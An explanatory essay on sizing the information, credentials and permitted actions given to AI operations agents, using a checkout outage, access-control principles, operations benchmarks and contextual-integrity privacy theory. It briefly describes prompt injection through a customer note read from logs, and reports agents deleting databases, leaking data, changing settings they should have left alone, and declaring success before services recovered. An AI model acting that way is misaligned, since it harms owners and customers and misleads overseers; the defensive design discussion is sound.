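# How much operational context and authority to give AI agents in infrastructure

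## What an operations agent is given, and the choice its owner faces

An operations agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools to monitor, diagnose or change running computer systems. The software around the model, called its harness, determines what the model can read, which tools it has and what it may do with them. Much of this work is done in the cloud, where companies rent machines, databases and networks from a provider and control them by sending commands over the internet. When something broke, an engineer used to read charts and log files, guess at a cause and type a command. Agents can now do each of these steps. Amazon offers AWS Ops Agent, and Microsoft offers Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running).

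The company that deploys an operations agent has to decide which information, credentials and permitted actions to give it. Together, these make up the agent's grant. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that owners want the productivity gains but are wary of giving agents too much power, so most have a person review critical decisions. The agent then spends its time waiting for people, which many users feel defeats the purpose of automation.

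### One incident, from alert to repair

Suppose an online shop's checkout service uses Kubernetes, a system that runs copies of a program across a group of machines, called a cluster, and replaces copies that fail. Each copy runs in a pod, and engineers divide the cluster into named compartments called namespaces. The checkout service has 12 pods and its own namespace. Each pod keeps connections open to the orders database, which accepts at most 200 in total. An engineer changes the service's deployment settings to raise the limit from 10 connections per pod to 50, which lets the service open up to 600 connections instead of 120. The database runs out of connections, new requests wait for one until they time out, and customers cannot pay.

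Microsoft's training exercise *Optimizing Azure Reliability using Azure SRE Agent* lists the stages of an agent's response as detect, investigate, explain, propose, approve, execute and verify. In the checkout incident, a monitoring rule fires when the share of failed payments crosses a threshold, and the harness starts the agent with the text of the alert. The agent queries telemetry, which is the metrics, logs and traces that a running system emits. The metrics show errors climbing from 14:05, the logs are full of timeouts on database connections, and the deployment history shows a settings change at 14:02. The agent hypothesizes that the change used up the connections. It also looks for evidence against this. A rush of customers could cause the same timeouts, but the agent finds that traffic is flat. It proposes restoring the old settings, waits for approval if its owner requires it, issues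 the command and checks the metrics to see whether the errors fall.

That last check matters because some actions relieve a symptom but leave the fault in place. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which a new release of a payment service fills up its memory and slows the checkout. Restarting a pod may reduce the delays for a while, but rolling back the release removes the cause. Even then, recovery is complete only once the service meets its target again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state. In the earlier checkout example, a restart frees the connections, but the new pods soon take them up again. Adding pods is an ordinary remedy for a slow service, but here it would make the problem worse because each new pod can take up another 50 connections.

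Agents can do the reading half of this loop quickly. In a demonstration by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, an alarm about server errors triggered the agent, which tested hypotheses until it found a database that was rejecting writes after a recent code deployment. Less than five minutes after the alarm, the agent had posted the change responsible to the team's chat and suggested either adding capacity or rolling back. AWS chose the case, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical incident takes.

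### Information, credentials and actions

The information in a grant is environment state, which consists of telemetry, configuration, deployment history and the map of service dependencies. With too little of it, the agent is guessing. *ARGUS* (2026), which presents a diagnostic agent for Kubernetes, explains that without live system state, a language model cannot tell the current incident from patterns from its training data. An agent that could not see the deployment history would find the timeouts, blame an overloaded database and miss the change at 14:02. AWS likewise treats the application map as the foundation for all of its agent's functions.

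An agent can also be given too much information. Logs and error messages can contain customers' details or passwords, and the harness often sends them to a model that another company runs. *MetaKube* (2026), which describes a diagnostic model that firms can run on their own machines, points out that regulation and data-sovereignty rules often rule this out. What an agent may properly see also depends on the setting the information comes from. Contextual integrity, a theory of appropriate information flow, deals with this question.

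A credential is a key, token or role that lets its holder perform operations on a system. An agent with too few credentials runs into authorization errors during an outage. Having too many is harder to notice because nothing fails. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, notes that one agent may hold credentials for the cloud provider, the email system, the code repository and the ticketing system. Even if each is suitably narrow, together they give the agent a range of access that nobody designed. A single credential can also allow more than its owner intended, as when a tool labelled "restart service" runs on a token that can also delete the database. Owners therefore need to watch the agent's effective authority, which is everything it can cause to happen, including through credentials it finds and systems it can trigger. They sometimes learn its extent only after an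 incident, as in the PocketOS deletion.

Action scope is the set of changes the agent may make and the conditions on them. If it is too small, the agent may identify the cause of the outage but be unable to fix it, so customers still cannot pay until an engineer reads the message. Too large a scope lets the agent act on a mistaken diagnosis and cause a second incident. Wheatley mentions agents that leaked customer data, took critical databases offline or deleted them while trying to finish a task.

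Owners can set action scope separately from credentials. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, permissions determine whether the Azure agent can reach a resource, run modes determine whether it must ask before acting, and the agent must satisfy both to act. Before Amazon's agent repairs something, AWS requires it to propose the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing it, and a person must approve the proposal before anything runs. A point where an action waits for a person's consent is called an approval gate.

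*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) defines the authority of an agent at level *k* as a triple, A_k = (T_k^read, T_k^write, G_k), where T_k^read and T_k^write are the tools for reading and for making changes, and G_k is the set of gates that the agent cannot bypass. In the formulation by Zhao and colleagues, the agent may act only within a set of allowed actions at every step, and further evidence can lower its uncertainty but cannot enlarge that set. Even an agent that is certain the database needs a restart may not restart it if restarts are outside the set.

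### Access control and its classic failures

Cloud providers control access through identities, roles and policies. An identity is an account for a person or a program. A role is a bundle of permissions, each allowing one operation on one resource. A policy is a rule that sets who may do what, where and under which conditions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) stresses the difference between authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorization, which determines whether that party may do what it requests. A valid token is evidence only of who is making the request.

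Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* explains that Azure creates an identity for each new agent, but the identity can do nothing until the owner assigns it resource groups, which are collections of related cloud resources. The owner then picks one of two permission levels. "Reader" grants roles for viewing resources and querying logs, and "Privileged" adds roles that can modify the kinds of resource in the group. Even a "Reader" agent can close alerts and update monitoring settings, because agents at both levels also receive a role across the whole subscription, the larger unit that contains the groups.

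The standard advice on how much to grant dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed least privilege as one of eight design principles. It says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. A companion principle is to refuse access by default, so that a mistake in the rules tends to block a legitimate request, which people notice, rather than allow an improper one, which they may miss.

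In practice, permissions often go far beyond what is needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privilege than they needed.

Least privilege concerns how much authority a program has. A different failure occurs when a program uses legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an example at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given a compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission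 to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The user could not have written to that file directly, but the compiler could, and it had no way to indicate that it meant to use the user's authority for this write and its own for the statistics. Hardy blamed "authority stemming from two sources". He favoured using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it, so that whoever names the file must also supply the permission.

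An agent's blast radius is the damage that one wrong or hostile use of its effective authority could do. Hartman gives the example of a cloud agent that reads metrics, queries a database, opens tickets and posts to a chat channel, with a long-lived credential for each. Anyone who subverts the agent once gains access to all four services.

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where an agent will read it, to make the agent act for the attacker. In the checkout incident, a shopper could type a sentence addressed to AI systems into the delivery-notes field. When the order failed, the service would write the note to its log, and the agent would read it there. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content causes the agent to misuse the authority of the person it works for. The log line corresponds to the file name in the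 Tymshare case, and the agent corresponds to the compiler.

### Why agents strain the older practice

Even before agents existed, companies rarely applied least privilege task by task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that nobody could issue a person new permissions for every task, so enterprises settled for permissions by role. Many have carried this practice over to agents. An enterprise agent typically receives a fixed set of tools at set-up and keeps all of them for every task in its session, according to *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026).

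The habit suits agents badly because one agent does many tasks and its owner doesn't know them in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with a phone app. A developer builds the app for a fixed purpose and lists the permissions it needs, and anyone with the code can check the list. An agent has only a request in ordinary language. It needs write access to one comment box if it is asked to comment on a bug report, but no write access if it is then asked to summarise the same report. A fixed set of permissions that covers every task will exceed what most tasks require.

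*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* proposes that software work out an agent's permissions when the task is assigned, since the task arrives as machine-readable text. This works best when the text implies the action, which an incident alert seldom does. "Checkout errors above 5%" could lead to a rollback, a restart, a call to the database team or no action, and the agent can find out which only by investigating.

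By then the agent has read logs that include text from strangers, and Christodorescu and colleagues leave open how to revise an agent's permissions safely once untrusted material is in its context. They also warn against leaving enforcement to the model, because if it refuses correctly 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for an agent's scope to adjust as its task changes, with explicit authorization for any increase.

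### Three candidate grants for the checkout agent

The owner of the checkout service has three packages to choose from.

| Grant | What the agent can read | What the agent can change |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Metrics, logs and deployment history | Nothing |
| Scoped-repair | The same | Rollback, restart and scaling in the checkout namespace |
| Administrator | Everything in the cloud account | Everything in the cloud account, including databases, backups and access rules |

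With the read-only grant, the agent finds the change at 14:02 and reports it, and the outage lasts until an engineer acts. With the scoped-repair grant, it can restore the old settings itself, but it can also scale the service to zero pods or roll back to a version with a known security hole. It cannot fix faults outside the namespace. With administrator access, it could raise the database's connection limit or repair faults that nobody foresaw, but it could also delete the orders.

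Published research offers the owner far more evidence about the read-only grant than about the other two. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models, classifying each by what it did in its developers' evaluation. Fourteen only advised a human, six investigated with read-only access and two made changes. Both of those worked within tight limits, and neither had a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. Bilal and colleagues, who used stricter criteria, counted 13 operational systems, of which eight only read and five could propose or carry out limited changes. None of the 13 had been evaluated on the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

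## Find out what the task needs

The owner of the checkout service needs to know how much access the work requires before choosing among the three grants. An engineer's own access is a poor guide, since companies often give people far more than they use. The owner can instead measure the need by running the agent on the same incidents under increasingly large grants, keeping the model, instructions and time limit fixed. The owner then chooses the smallest grant under which the agent performs about as well as it does under the best one, because a larger grant adds exposure without resolving more incidents.

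### Five levels of provision in two simulated plants

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations*, applied this method to physical infrastructure. They simulated a data hall with ten racks of liquid-cooled servers and a power grid with 14 substations, and wrote 120 tasks for each. One agent, running GPT-5.4, attempted every task with a limit of 20 rounds of tool calls and five minutes. They varied only the information and tools available to the agent.

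To sort the tasks, they described any plant with two equations:

x_{t+1} = F_m(x_t, a_t, d_t) + noise

y_t = G_m(x_t) + noise

Here y is the sensor readings, x is the underlying physical state, and m is the mechanism, meaning the plant's structure and rules of behaviour. The operator's interventions, a, and outside disturbances, d, change the state. A task can concern y, x or m, in the present or the future, and can require a report or an action. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 classes, with ten tasks per class in each plant. Diagnosis, for example, is a report on the present mechanism. In the checkout incident, the error rate is a signal (y), the number of requests stuck waiting inside the pods may be a hidden state (x), and the connection limits are part of the mechanism (m).

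Each of the five levels includes everything in the levels below it. For each level, the table gives the nearest equivalent for the checkout agent and the average score, from 0 to 1, over all the tasks in each plant.

| Level | What it adds | Checkout equivalent | Liquid cooling | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Nothing beyond the task text | The alert | 0.253 | 0.191 |
| K2 | Manuals and procedures | Runbooks, design documents | 0.216 | 0.197 |
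| K3 | Telemetry | Metrics, logs, deployment history | 0.581 | 0.502 |
| K4 | Structure and physical rules | Service map, connection limits | 0.560 | 0.566 |
| K5 | A simulator for trying things out | A test copy of the service | 0.680 | 0.773 |

The agent's interface left out tools above its level, so it could not use them by ignoring an instruction. Telemetry brought the largest improvement in both plants, while manuals alone barely helped.

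For each task class T, the selection rule picks

G(T) = min { K : μ(T, K) ≥ max_K′ μ(T, K′) − ε },

where μ(T, K) is the average score at level K and ε is a tolerance, which Lin and colleagues set at 0.05. Take diagnosis in the liquid-cooling plant. Over all ten tasks, the agent averaged 0.36, 0.29, 0.90, 0.87 and 0.85 from K1 to K5. The best score is 0.90, so any level that reaches 0.85 qualifies, and the rule picks K3.

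The rule compares each level only with the best one, so it can choose a level where the agent still does badly. One class of tasks in the liquid-cooling plant required the agent to work out how an action would change a hidden temperature. No level scored above 0.35, but the rule still assigned the class to K2 because the agent scored about as poorly with manuals as with a simulator. An owner who copies the rule should add a minimum score, below which the agent doesn't get the task.

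### Where a smaller grant was enough

Seven of the 12 classes in liquid cooling and eight in the power grid needed the simulator. Diagnosis did not need it, and in the grid the agent scored 0.93 on diagnosis at K3, K4 and K5. Choosing a measure that would change how the plant behaved later was much more demanding, and the grid score for that task rose from 0.40 with telemetry to 1.00 with the simulator.

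The same class of task could also need different levels in different plants. When the task was to estimate a present hidden state, the grid score rose from 0.23 with telemetry to 0.63 with the plant's structure and physical rules, and to 0.90 with the simulator. The grid's telemetry left out some of the quantities the agent was asked for, so it had to compute them. In the liquid-cooling plant, the score for the same class fell from 0.59 at K3 to 0.46 at K5. With a simulator, the agent ran what-if experiments when it could have read the trend, and it sometimes used up its rounds of tool calls on them.

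Lin and colleagues used half of the tasks to set the levels and the other half to try several ways of choosing a grant. Token use measures how much text the model processed and is given relative to full provision.

| How the agent got its level | Liquid: score | Liquid: tokens | Grid: score | Grid: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always K5 | 0.652 | 1.00 | 0.806 | 1.00 |
| Measured level | 0.670 | 0.86 | 0.762 | 0.88 |
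| Measured level, then K5 after a failed self-check | 0.715 | 1.15 | 0.782 | 1.03 |
| Start at K1 and widen step by step | 0.664 | 1.33 | 0.742 | 1.75 |
| The model picks its own level | 0.626 | 0.93 | 0.744 | 1.03 |
| Level most common in published research | 0.658 | 0.89 | 0.664 | 1.01 |

In liquid cooling, the agent scored best when it started with little context and authority and received more after failing a self-check. In the power grid, full context and authority scored higher than any smaller amount. Letting the model choose its own level did worse than giving it everything in both systems. Copying other researchers' usual practice worked badly in the grid, even though that practice was identified from 1,220 papers.

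The gain from 0.652 to 0.715 is probably not due to the smaller start alone, because an agent that widens its grant also gets a second attempt. Without that attempt, the measured level scored 0.670, which is statistically indistinguishable from full provision. Reflexion, a method that lets the agent retry with everything available from the start, reached 0.711. The clearer benefit of starting small was lower token use, since Reflexion used almost twice as many tokens for the same accuracy.

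Widening the grant on demand also depends on the agent noticing that it has failed, because a wrong answer that passes the self-check never leads to a wider grant. The self-check triggered a retry in 12% of liquid cooling runs and 14% of grid runs, and it passed wrong answers more often than it rejected right ones.

### What carries over to a cloud service

The method can be used elsewhere, and the warning against assuming that one grant suits every task still applies. The levels may also work for a different model. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B the levels they had measured with GPT-5.4, and it scored 0.726 in liquid cooling and 0.797 in the grid, compared with 0.706 and 0.808 with full provision. The levels were less stable across tasks. When the researchers measured them again on the other half of the tasks, the chosen level changed in 10 of the 24 combinations of class and plant.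 Five tasks per class are too few to choose a level reliably, and an owner with only a handful of past incidents would have the same problem.

The numbers are weak evidence about Kubernetes. A physical plant can be simulated faithfully because it follows known equations. A test copy of the checkout service can show that a rollback starts cleanly, but it won't reproduce the evening's customer traffic. Each task was also a single question, whereas an incident involves several in sequence, and an early mistake spoils the later steps.

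The more serious gap is that the agent never operated a plant at any level. In the tasks that called for an action, it named one, such as the lowest safe pump speed, and the graders compared it with the simulator's best answer. The study therefore measures how much information and analysis a task needs, but not how much permission to make changes, which is the difference between the read-only grant and the scoped-repair grant.

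### How well agents do the job now

Permission to make repairs is of little use if the agent cannot make them. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can diagnose and repair 90 problems in live Kubernetes systems. For each problem, the software starts an application, sends it user traffic and plants a fault, such as a wrong network port or a failing disk. The agent can query metrics, logs and traces and run commands in kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool. It first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model grades against a nine-question checklist. It then submits a repair, which automatic checks grade by the condition of the system.

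The study tested four pairings of an agent with a model and ran each problem three times. Depending on the pairing and whether there was background noise, the agents correctly diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of the problems and repaired 40.4% to 78.5%. They still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of the cases they misdiagnosed, sometimes because a familiar remedy happened to work and sometimes because the agent saw that the fault persisted and tried something else. Part of the repair rate therefore comes from trial and error on a live system. Giving an agent read-only access rules out those repairs but also avoids the risk of attempting them.

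The noise consisted of harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated pod crashing and recovering. It lowered the diagnosis rate for every pairing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 72.6% to 62.6%, and OpenAI's Codex fell from 70.0% to 59.3%. The agents tended to assume the first plausible anomaly was the fault. In several cases they found evidence of the real cause, then discarded it because it was unrelated to the anomaly they were pursuing. If an unrelated pod had restarted at 14:04, the checkout agent might have blamed that.

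Unfamiliar faults were harder still. Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.8% of noise-free runs on problems from older benchmarks, but only 28.2% on 13 problems of new types. When the fault was a failing disk, the agents blamed the application's error handling, and none proposed examining the disk. Wider access would not have helped, because they did not look for the missing evidence.

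An agent on duty also has to handle several faults at once. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, put agents in charge of a live application for 90 minutes while about 60 faults arrived, with around six active at any time. Every two minutes, the harness ran the agent with the alerts so far and the agent's own notes. For each fault, the agent earned a third of a point for grouping the alerts correctly, another third for also naming the responsible service and the faulty component or change, and the last third for also repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It grouped the alerts correctly for 77.5% of faults, located 49.1% and repaired 1.7%, and no method repaired more than 2.4%.

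These repair rates come from a benchmark designed as a stress test. It removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, so a slow repair gets no credit, and the researchers used two models that fitted a budget of $8 per run. A simple agent handled none of the faults from start to finish on the full schedule, but it handled 16.7% when a run contained only five faults. The shorter runs also differed in other ways.

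Two of the runs contained a fault much like the one at the shop, a bad release that called for a rollback. In one, the best-scoring agent rolled back the checkout service three minutes after the fault appeared, and the service recovered. In the other, on a different application, Claude Code identified the affected service but rolled back too late, after trying two useless configuration changes and a patch that the harness rejected. Both agents had the same tools, so the outcomes differed because of how they used them. Using the tools badly can also be worse than leaving the system alone. With the model Kimi K2.5, four of the methods left users with between a quarter and a half more failed or slow requests than no intervention would have.

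*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a stricter standard for repair. Its 20 tasks run on three large applications: a workplace chat system, an online-shop platform and a business-management system. After the agent finishes, the test software keeps sending traffic, then restarts the service or triggers the fault again to check that the repair holds. It also checks that the agent stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data intact. Over 3,000 trials with ten models, the best configuration passed 64.3%.

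Agents often failed even after making the right repair. In 55% of the trials with usable records, the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, but only 59% of those trials passed. Of the 672 that failed, 340 failed only because the service had not yet recovered when the agent reported success. Most of the others failed a safety check, some because the agent had gone on to change settings it should have left alone.

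Letting the models think for longer did little to raise their pass rate. For the eight models with five settings for reasoning effort, the rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, and the uncertainty range for that gain includes zero. The average cost per trial at the highest setting was 2.3 times that at the lowest. An owner who is disappointed by an agent's repairs can't expect to improve them by choosing a higher effort setting.

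Incident-Arena comes close to measuring the value of access, but each task comes with only one of its three kinds. A confined agent works through a few diagnostic and repair interfaces, a "shell-visible" agent can also open a restricted command line inside selected pods, and a "build-capable" agent can edit and rebuild one service. Agents get build access only for faults in the program's code or image, and 13 of the 20 tasks use the chat system. If build-capable agents passed more often, the cause might be the access, the application or the type of fault. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that application, fault type and when the fault appears vary together. Isolating the value of access would require running the same fault with two kinds of access.

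### Which information helps a cloud diagnosis

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons for information in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. They gave language models alerts drawn from the metrics, logs and traces of two cloud applications, then withheld one of the three at a time. Their experiments covered 48,000 runs with six models. Without metrics, the models were typically 7 to 15 percentage points worse at locating the fault. Without logs, they were up to 13 points worse at naming its type.

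The models usually made better diagnoses without traces, which record a request's path from service to service. Withholding traces raised the share of diagnoses with both the right location and type by up to 7 percentage points. Trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models focused on which service called which and ignored other links, such as which services shared a machine.

These open models were already ageing, and they were weak at the job. On the harder application, the best of them had the right answer among its top three in only 9% of cases. Even so, *MicroRCA-Agent* (2025) also found metrics the most useful source for another diagnostic system. That system scored 42.78 points with metrics alone, 31.09 with traces alone and 23.59 with logs alone, but the best combination was logs and metrics, without traces.

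The owner should let the agent choose what to read as it investigates. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared diagnostic methods on 90 failures from eight public datasets, giving every method access to the same data. Simple harnesses that left the investigation to the model gave the right cause as their first answer in 65% to 77% of cases, compared with 16% to 53% for five published agents whose programs prescribed part of the investigation.

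One case in the experiment shows how a prescribed procedure can fail. An inventory service had stopped receiving calls, and the shopping-cart service that depended on it was logging refused connections. One published agent followed a procedure with no step for reading logs, so it wrongly identified the cart service as the cause. The agents with simple harnesses found the log line and identified the inventory service. All the methods had the same amount of data, so the experiment tests who should choose what an agent reads, but not how much access to grant it.

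The two results are consistent if a large volume of data mainly reduces accuracy when the harness gives the model everything at once. Riddell and colleagues gave the models all the alerts in their opening instructions. Bi and colleagues' two most accurate harnesses let the model query the data, and the model read only a small part of it. With the cheaper of two OpenAI models, Codex queried 16% of the services, pods and machines in a system. With the stronger one, it queried 12% and its accuracy was 18 percentage points higher. The parts an agent needs to query depend on the fault, so it needs permission to read much more than it will read in any one incident.

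A ready-made map of the system may save the agent some of that searching. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, gave four agents a model of one demonstration application's dependencies and likely causes of failure. The agents' accuracy in finding the root cause rose from 75% to 100%, and they used 60% fewer tokens. These results come from 72 runs by the company that sells the product, so they deserve little weight. Records of past incidents may also help. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) cites evidence that linking a new incident to earlier ones reduces repair effort, and notes that current agents start each incident without that history.

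These comparisons all vary what the agent can read or how it reads it. None tests the same agent on the same cloud fault with and without permission to make changes, so the case for letting agents make scoped repairs still rests on general repair rates like those in SREGym and Incident-Arena.

### What the checkout agent needs

For the checkout incident, the owner can work out the need by following the diagnosis and asking what each step depends on.

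| Step | What the agent must read | What it must change |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the fault | The alert and the share of failed payments | Nothing |
| Rule out a rush of customers | Traffic to the checkout service | Nothing |
| Find the symptom inside the service | Logs from the checkout pods | Nothing |
| Find the cause | Deployment history and the settings before and after 14:02 | Nothing |
| Test the explanation | Number of pods, open database connections and the database's limit of 200 | Nothing |
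| Repair | The identity of the last good version | The checkout deployment, to restore that version |
| Verify | Progress of the rollback, then failed payments and open connections until both settle | Nothing |

This resembles what agents read in practice. In SREGym, 60% to 72% of the agents' tool calls were read-only kubectl commands, and the agents ran about 19 to 28 of these before attempting a repair. They mostly inspected pods, deployments and stored configuration. None of the steps requires the contents of an order or a customer's name. The agent needs the database's connection count and limit, which lie outside the checkout namespace, but it can get both from monitoring without logging in to the database.

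An agent needs to read much more than it needs to change, which is a reason to set read and write access separately. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing so, with read-only access as the default. Its example is an agent that diagnoses a failed release and proposes a rollback, naming the service, the version to restore and the expected effect. The read-only grant is enough for this. The scoped-repair grant adds permission for the rollback, but also for restarting and scaling, which this incident does not require.

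In other incidents, a hung pod may need a restart, or a real rush of customers may need more pods. The owner has to issue the grant before knowing which fault will come next, so the test set should consist of the faults the checkout service has had, plus a few plausible ones it hasn't. An operation belongs in the grant only if the agent fails to resolve some of those incidents without it.

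## Decide which information the agent should see

Each item on the checkout agent's reading list helps with the repair, but before adding information to the grant, the owner also has to ask whether sending it to the recipient fits the terms on which the shop holds it. For example, a log line about a failed payment may include an email address that the customer gave the shop to get a receipt, and the harness may pass the whole line to a model that another company runs.

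### What makes a flow of information appropriate

Contextual integrity is one way to answer that question. Nissenbaum (2004) developed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain why people object to surveillance even in public, where anyone can see them. She argued that each social setting has its own norms about which information people may reveal there and how others may pass it on. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a medical setting, where it is appropriate to share details of your physical condition but not your salary.

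Nissenbaum (2009), in *Privacy in Context*, argued that people who complain about privacy mind improper sharing and accept that sharing as such is crucial to social life. Extracts from the book on the website of Internet2, a network consortium of American universities, name the parameters that define a norm:

- The sender passes the information on.
- The recipient receives it.
- The subject is the person it concerns.
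- The information type is the kind of information, such as a diagnosis or a home address.
- The transmission principle is the condition on which it passes, such as consent, confidentiality, legal compulsion or the recipient's need to know.

Need is therefore one possible value of one parameter, so a flow of information can meet a real need and still reach the wrong recipient or break a promise of confidentiality.

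Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, insists on specifying all five parameters, because omitting one can hide a change. For example, people on a street can look back at a passer-by, but they cannot see who is watching them through a street camera. The camera therefore changes the transmission principle even though, as its operator may point out, any passer-by could see the same information.

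The theory starts from entrenched norms, the expectations that custom, law or professional duty has established in a setting. To judge a new practice, an evaluator describes it as a set of information flows, identifies the setting, specifies the parameters of each flow and looks for departures from those norms. Any departure counts as a prima facie violation and creates a presumption against the practice. The evaluator then weighs the harms and benefits to the people affected, wider values such as freedom and fairness, and the purposes of the setting. A practice that does better than the old norm on these counts overcomes the presumption. For example, doctors who report certain diseases to public health officials depart from strict confidentiality but support the aims of health care.

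Nissenbaum starts by favouring existing norms because she presumes they reflect a settled compromise among many interests. She concedes that critics may call this naive and say the norms reflect only the preferences of the powerful. In the 2019 article, she drops the requirement to find an older practice for comparison. If nothing similar came before, the evaluator can map the information flows, then assess the interests, values and purposes directly.

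### Four flows in the checkout incident

Having an agent send a shop's operating data to an outside model is a new practice, so the owner can apply this procedure to the agent's data flows. The last column gives the norm a typical shop would already have.

| Flow | From and to | Subject | Information type | Usual transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's email address in an error log | Shop to model provider | The customer | Contact details tied to an order | In confidence, to complete the order |
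| Database password in a configuration dump | Shop to model provider | The shop, and the customers whose orders it protects | Secret | Only to the program that logs in with it |
| Service dependency map | Shop to model provider | The shop | System design | In confidence, to staff and contractors who run the system |
| Incident findings on a public status page | Agent to anyone | The shop, its engineers and perhaps customers | Cause and course of the outage | Publication of what customers need to know |

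The email address goes to the model provider, a recipient the customer has never dealt with. That might still fit the norm, since shops already pass addresses to delivery firms and payment processors that work under contract, but the model provider is comparable only if its contract binds it in the same way. How the provider uses the address also matters. Use isn't one of the five parameters, though Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded that the theory should add it. Until then, the owner can write "only to diagnose this incident, and never to train a model" into the transmission principle. Even on those terms, the address doesn't help diagnose the checkout fault, so the harness should mask it rather than expose the customer for no benefit.

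The theory is about personal information, so applying it to a password means extending it, with the shop's security rules in place of a social norm. Those rules allow the password to go to the program that logs in with it. Sending it to a model provider changes both the recipient and the condition under which it is shared, and also creates a way to gain further authority. To diagnose an outage, the agent may need to see that a password exists and when it last changed, because an expired password can cause one, but it never needs the password itself.

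The dependency map doesn't describe any individual, and contractors who help run a system commonly see such maps. The shop can send the map to the provider if the provider accepts the same duty of confidentiality as they do, since it would be shared for the same purpose. The provider shouldn't pass it on, because an attacker could use it to choose targets.

Anyone can read the status page. Customers expect to learn there that payments failed from 14:05 and when they resumed. The agent's full findings may also name the engineer who changed the settings, quote log lines and mention that the database accepts only 200 connections, from which an attacker could estimate how many it would take to block the checkout. These details may be appropriate in the team's chat, but for the status page the owner should have the agent draft a notice from a short list of permitted facts and have a person publish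 it.

### Where need and appropriateness disagree

Suppose that payments fail only for customers whose email addresses contain an apostrophe. If every address is masked, the agent cannot find the fault because it cannot see the apostrophe. But sending the real addresses to the provider would still violate customers' expectations. Instead, the owner could have the harness invent an address with the same punctuation, or search the logs on the shop's own machines and report that every failing address contains an apostrophe.

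Once the harness has removed customer identifiers from traces, the shop can send them on the same terms as the map. But no step of the checkout diagnosis uses traces, and the models that Riddell and colleagues tested usually made better diagnoses without them. The owner can leave traces out until an incident in the test set shows that the agent needs them.

### Telemetry without settled norms

Much of what the agent reads, such as a count of database connections, isn't about any particular person. People have no settled expectation about where such data may go, so it is doubtful that a theory built on social norms applies to it. Nissenbaum raises this difficulty herself, using the term "data primitives" for raw signals, such as the electrical pulse of a mouse click, to which no norm applies until someone interprets them. In one of her cases, a manufacturer of lighting and heating controls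 insisted that it could not design privacy into its system because the data came only from temperature, light and motion sensors, even though the readings could show which rooms people were in.

She answers that the norms for what someone can infer from data may also apply to the raw data. The United States tightened control over Social Security numbers once it became clear that criminals used them for identity fraud, although each number is only a string of digits. She would also make those who process data prove that the results cause no harm. However, she offers no clear recommendations and admits that developers often cannot predict what others could infer.

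The shop's owner should sort log fields by what the recipient could learn from combining them, and treat fields that lead back to a person as customer data. For example, a timestamp, an order number and a delivery postcode may together identify one person. A connection count can't be traced to a customer, so the owner only has to consider whether the recipient needs it and whether it is confidential to the business.

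Experts disagree about how well the theory of contextual integrity applies to agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a March 2026 workshop of 30 specialists. Some held that researchers must discard the theory because agents work in settings that do not yet have well-defined norms. Others thought the underlying idea was sound but wanted a new way of applying it. The dispute matters little for customers' addresses and passwords, because norms for handling them existed before agents did. It matters more for information that agents produce, such as notes carried from one incident to the next. The owner has to write the norms for that information, and the theory mainly supplies a list of points to settle.

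### What agents disclose when the choice is theirs

An owner who shows the agent everything relies on it to pass on only what is appropriate. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested that judgement in 15 computer-use agents, which read and act across a person's applications. They used 117 scenarios, none involving an attacker. Each filled a workspace with messages, calendar entries and lists, then set an everyday task, such as sending a colleague a status update. The researchers marked some items the agent had to include and others it had to leave out.

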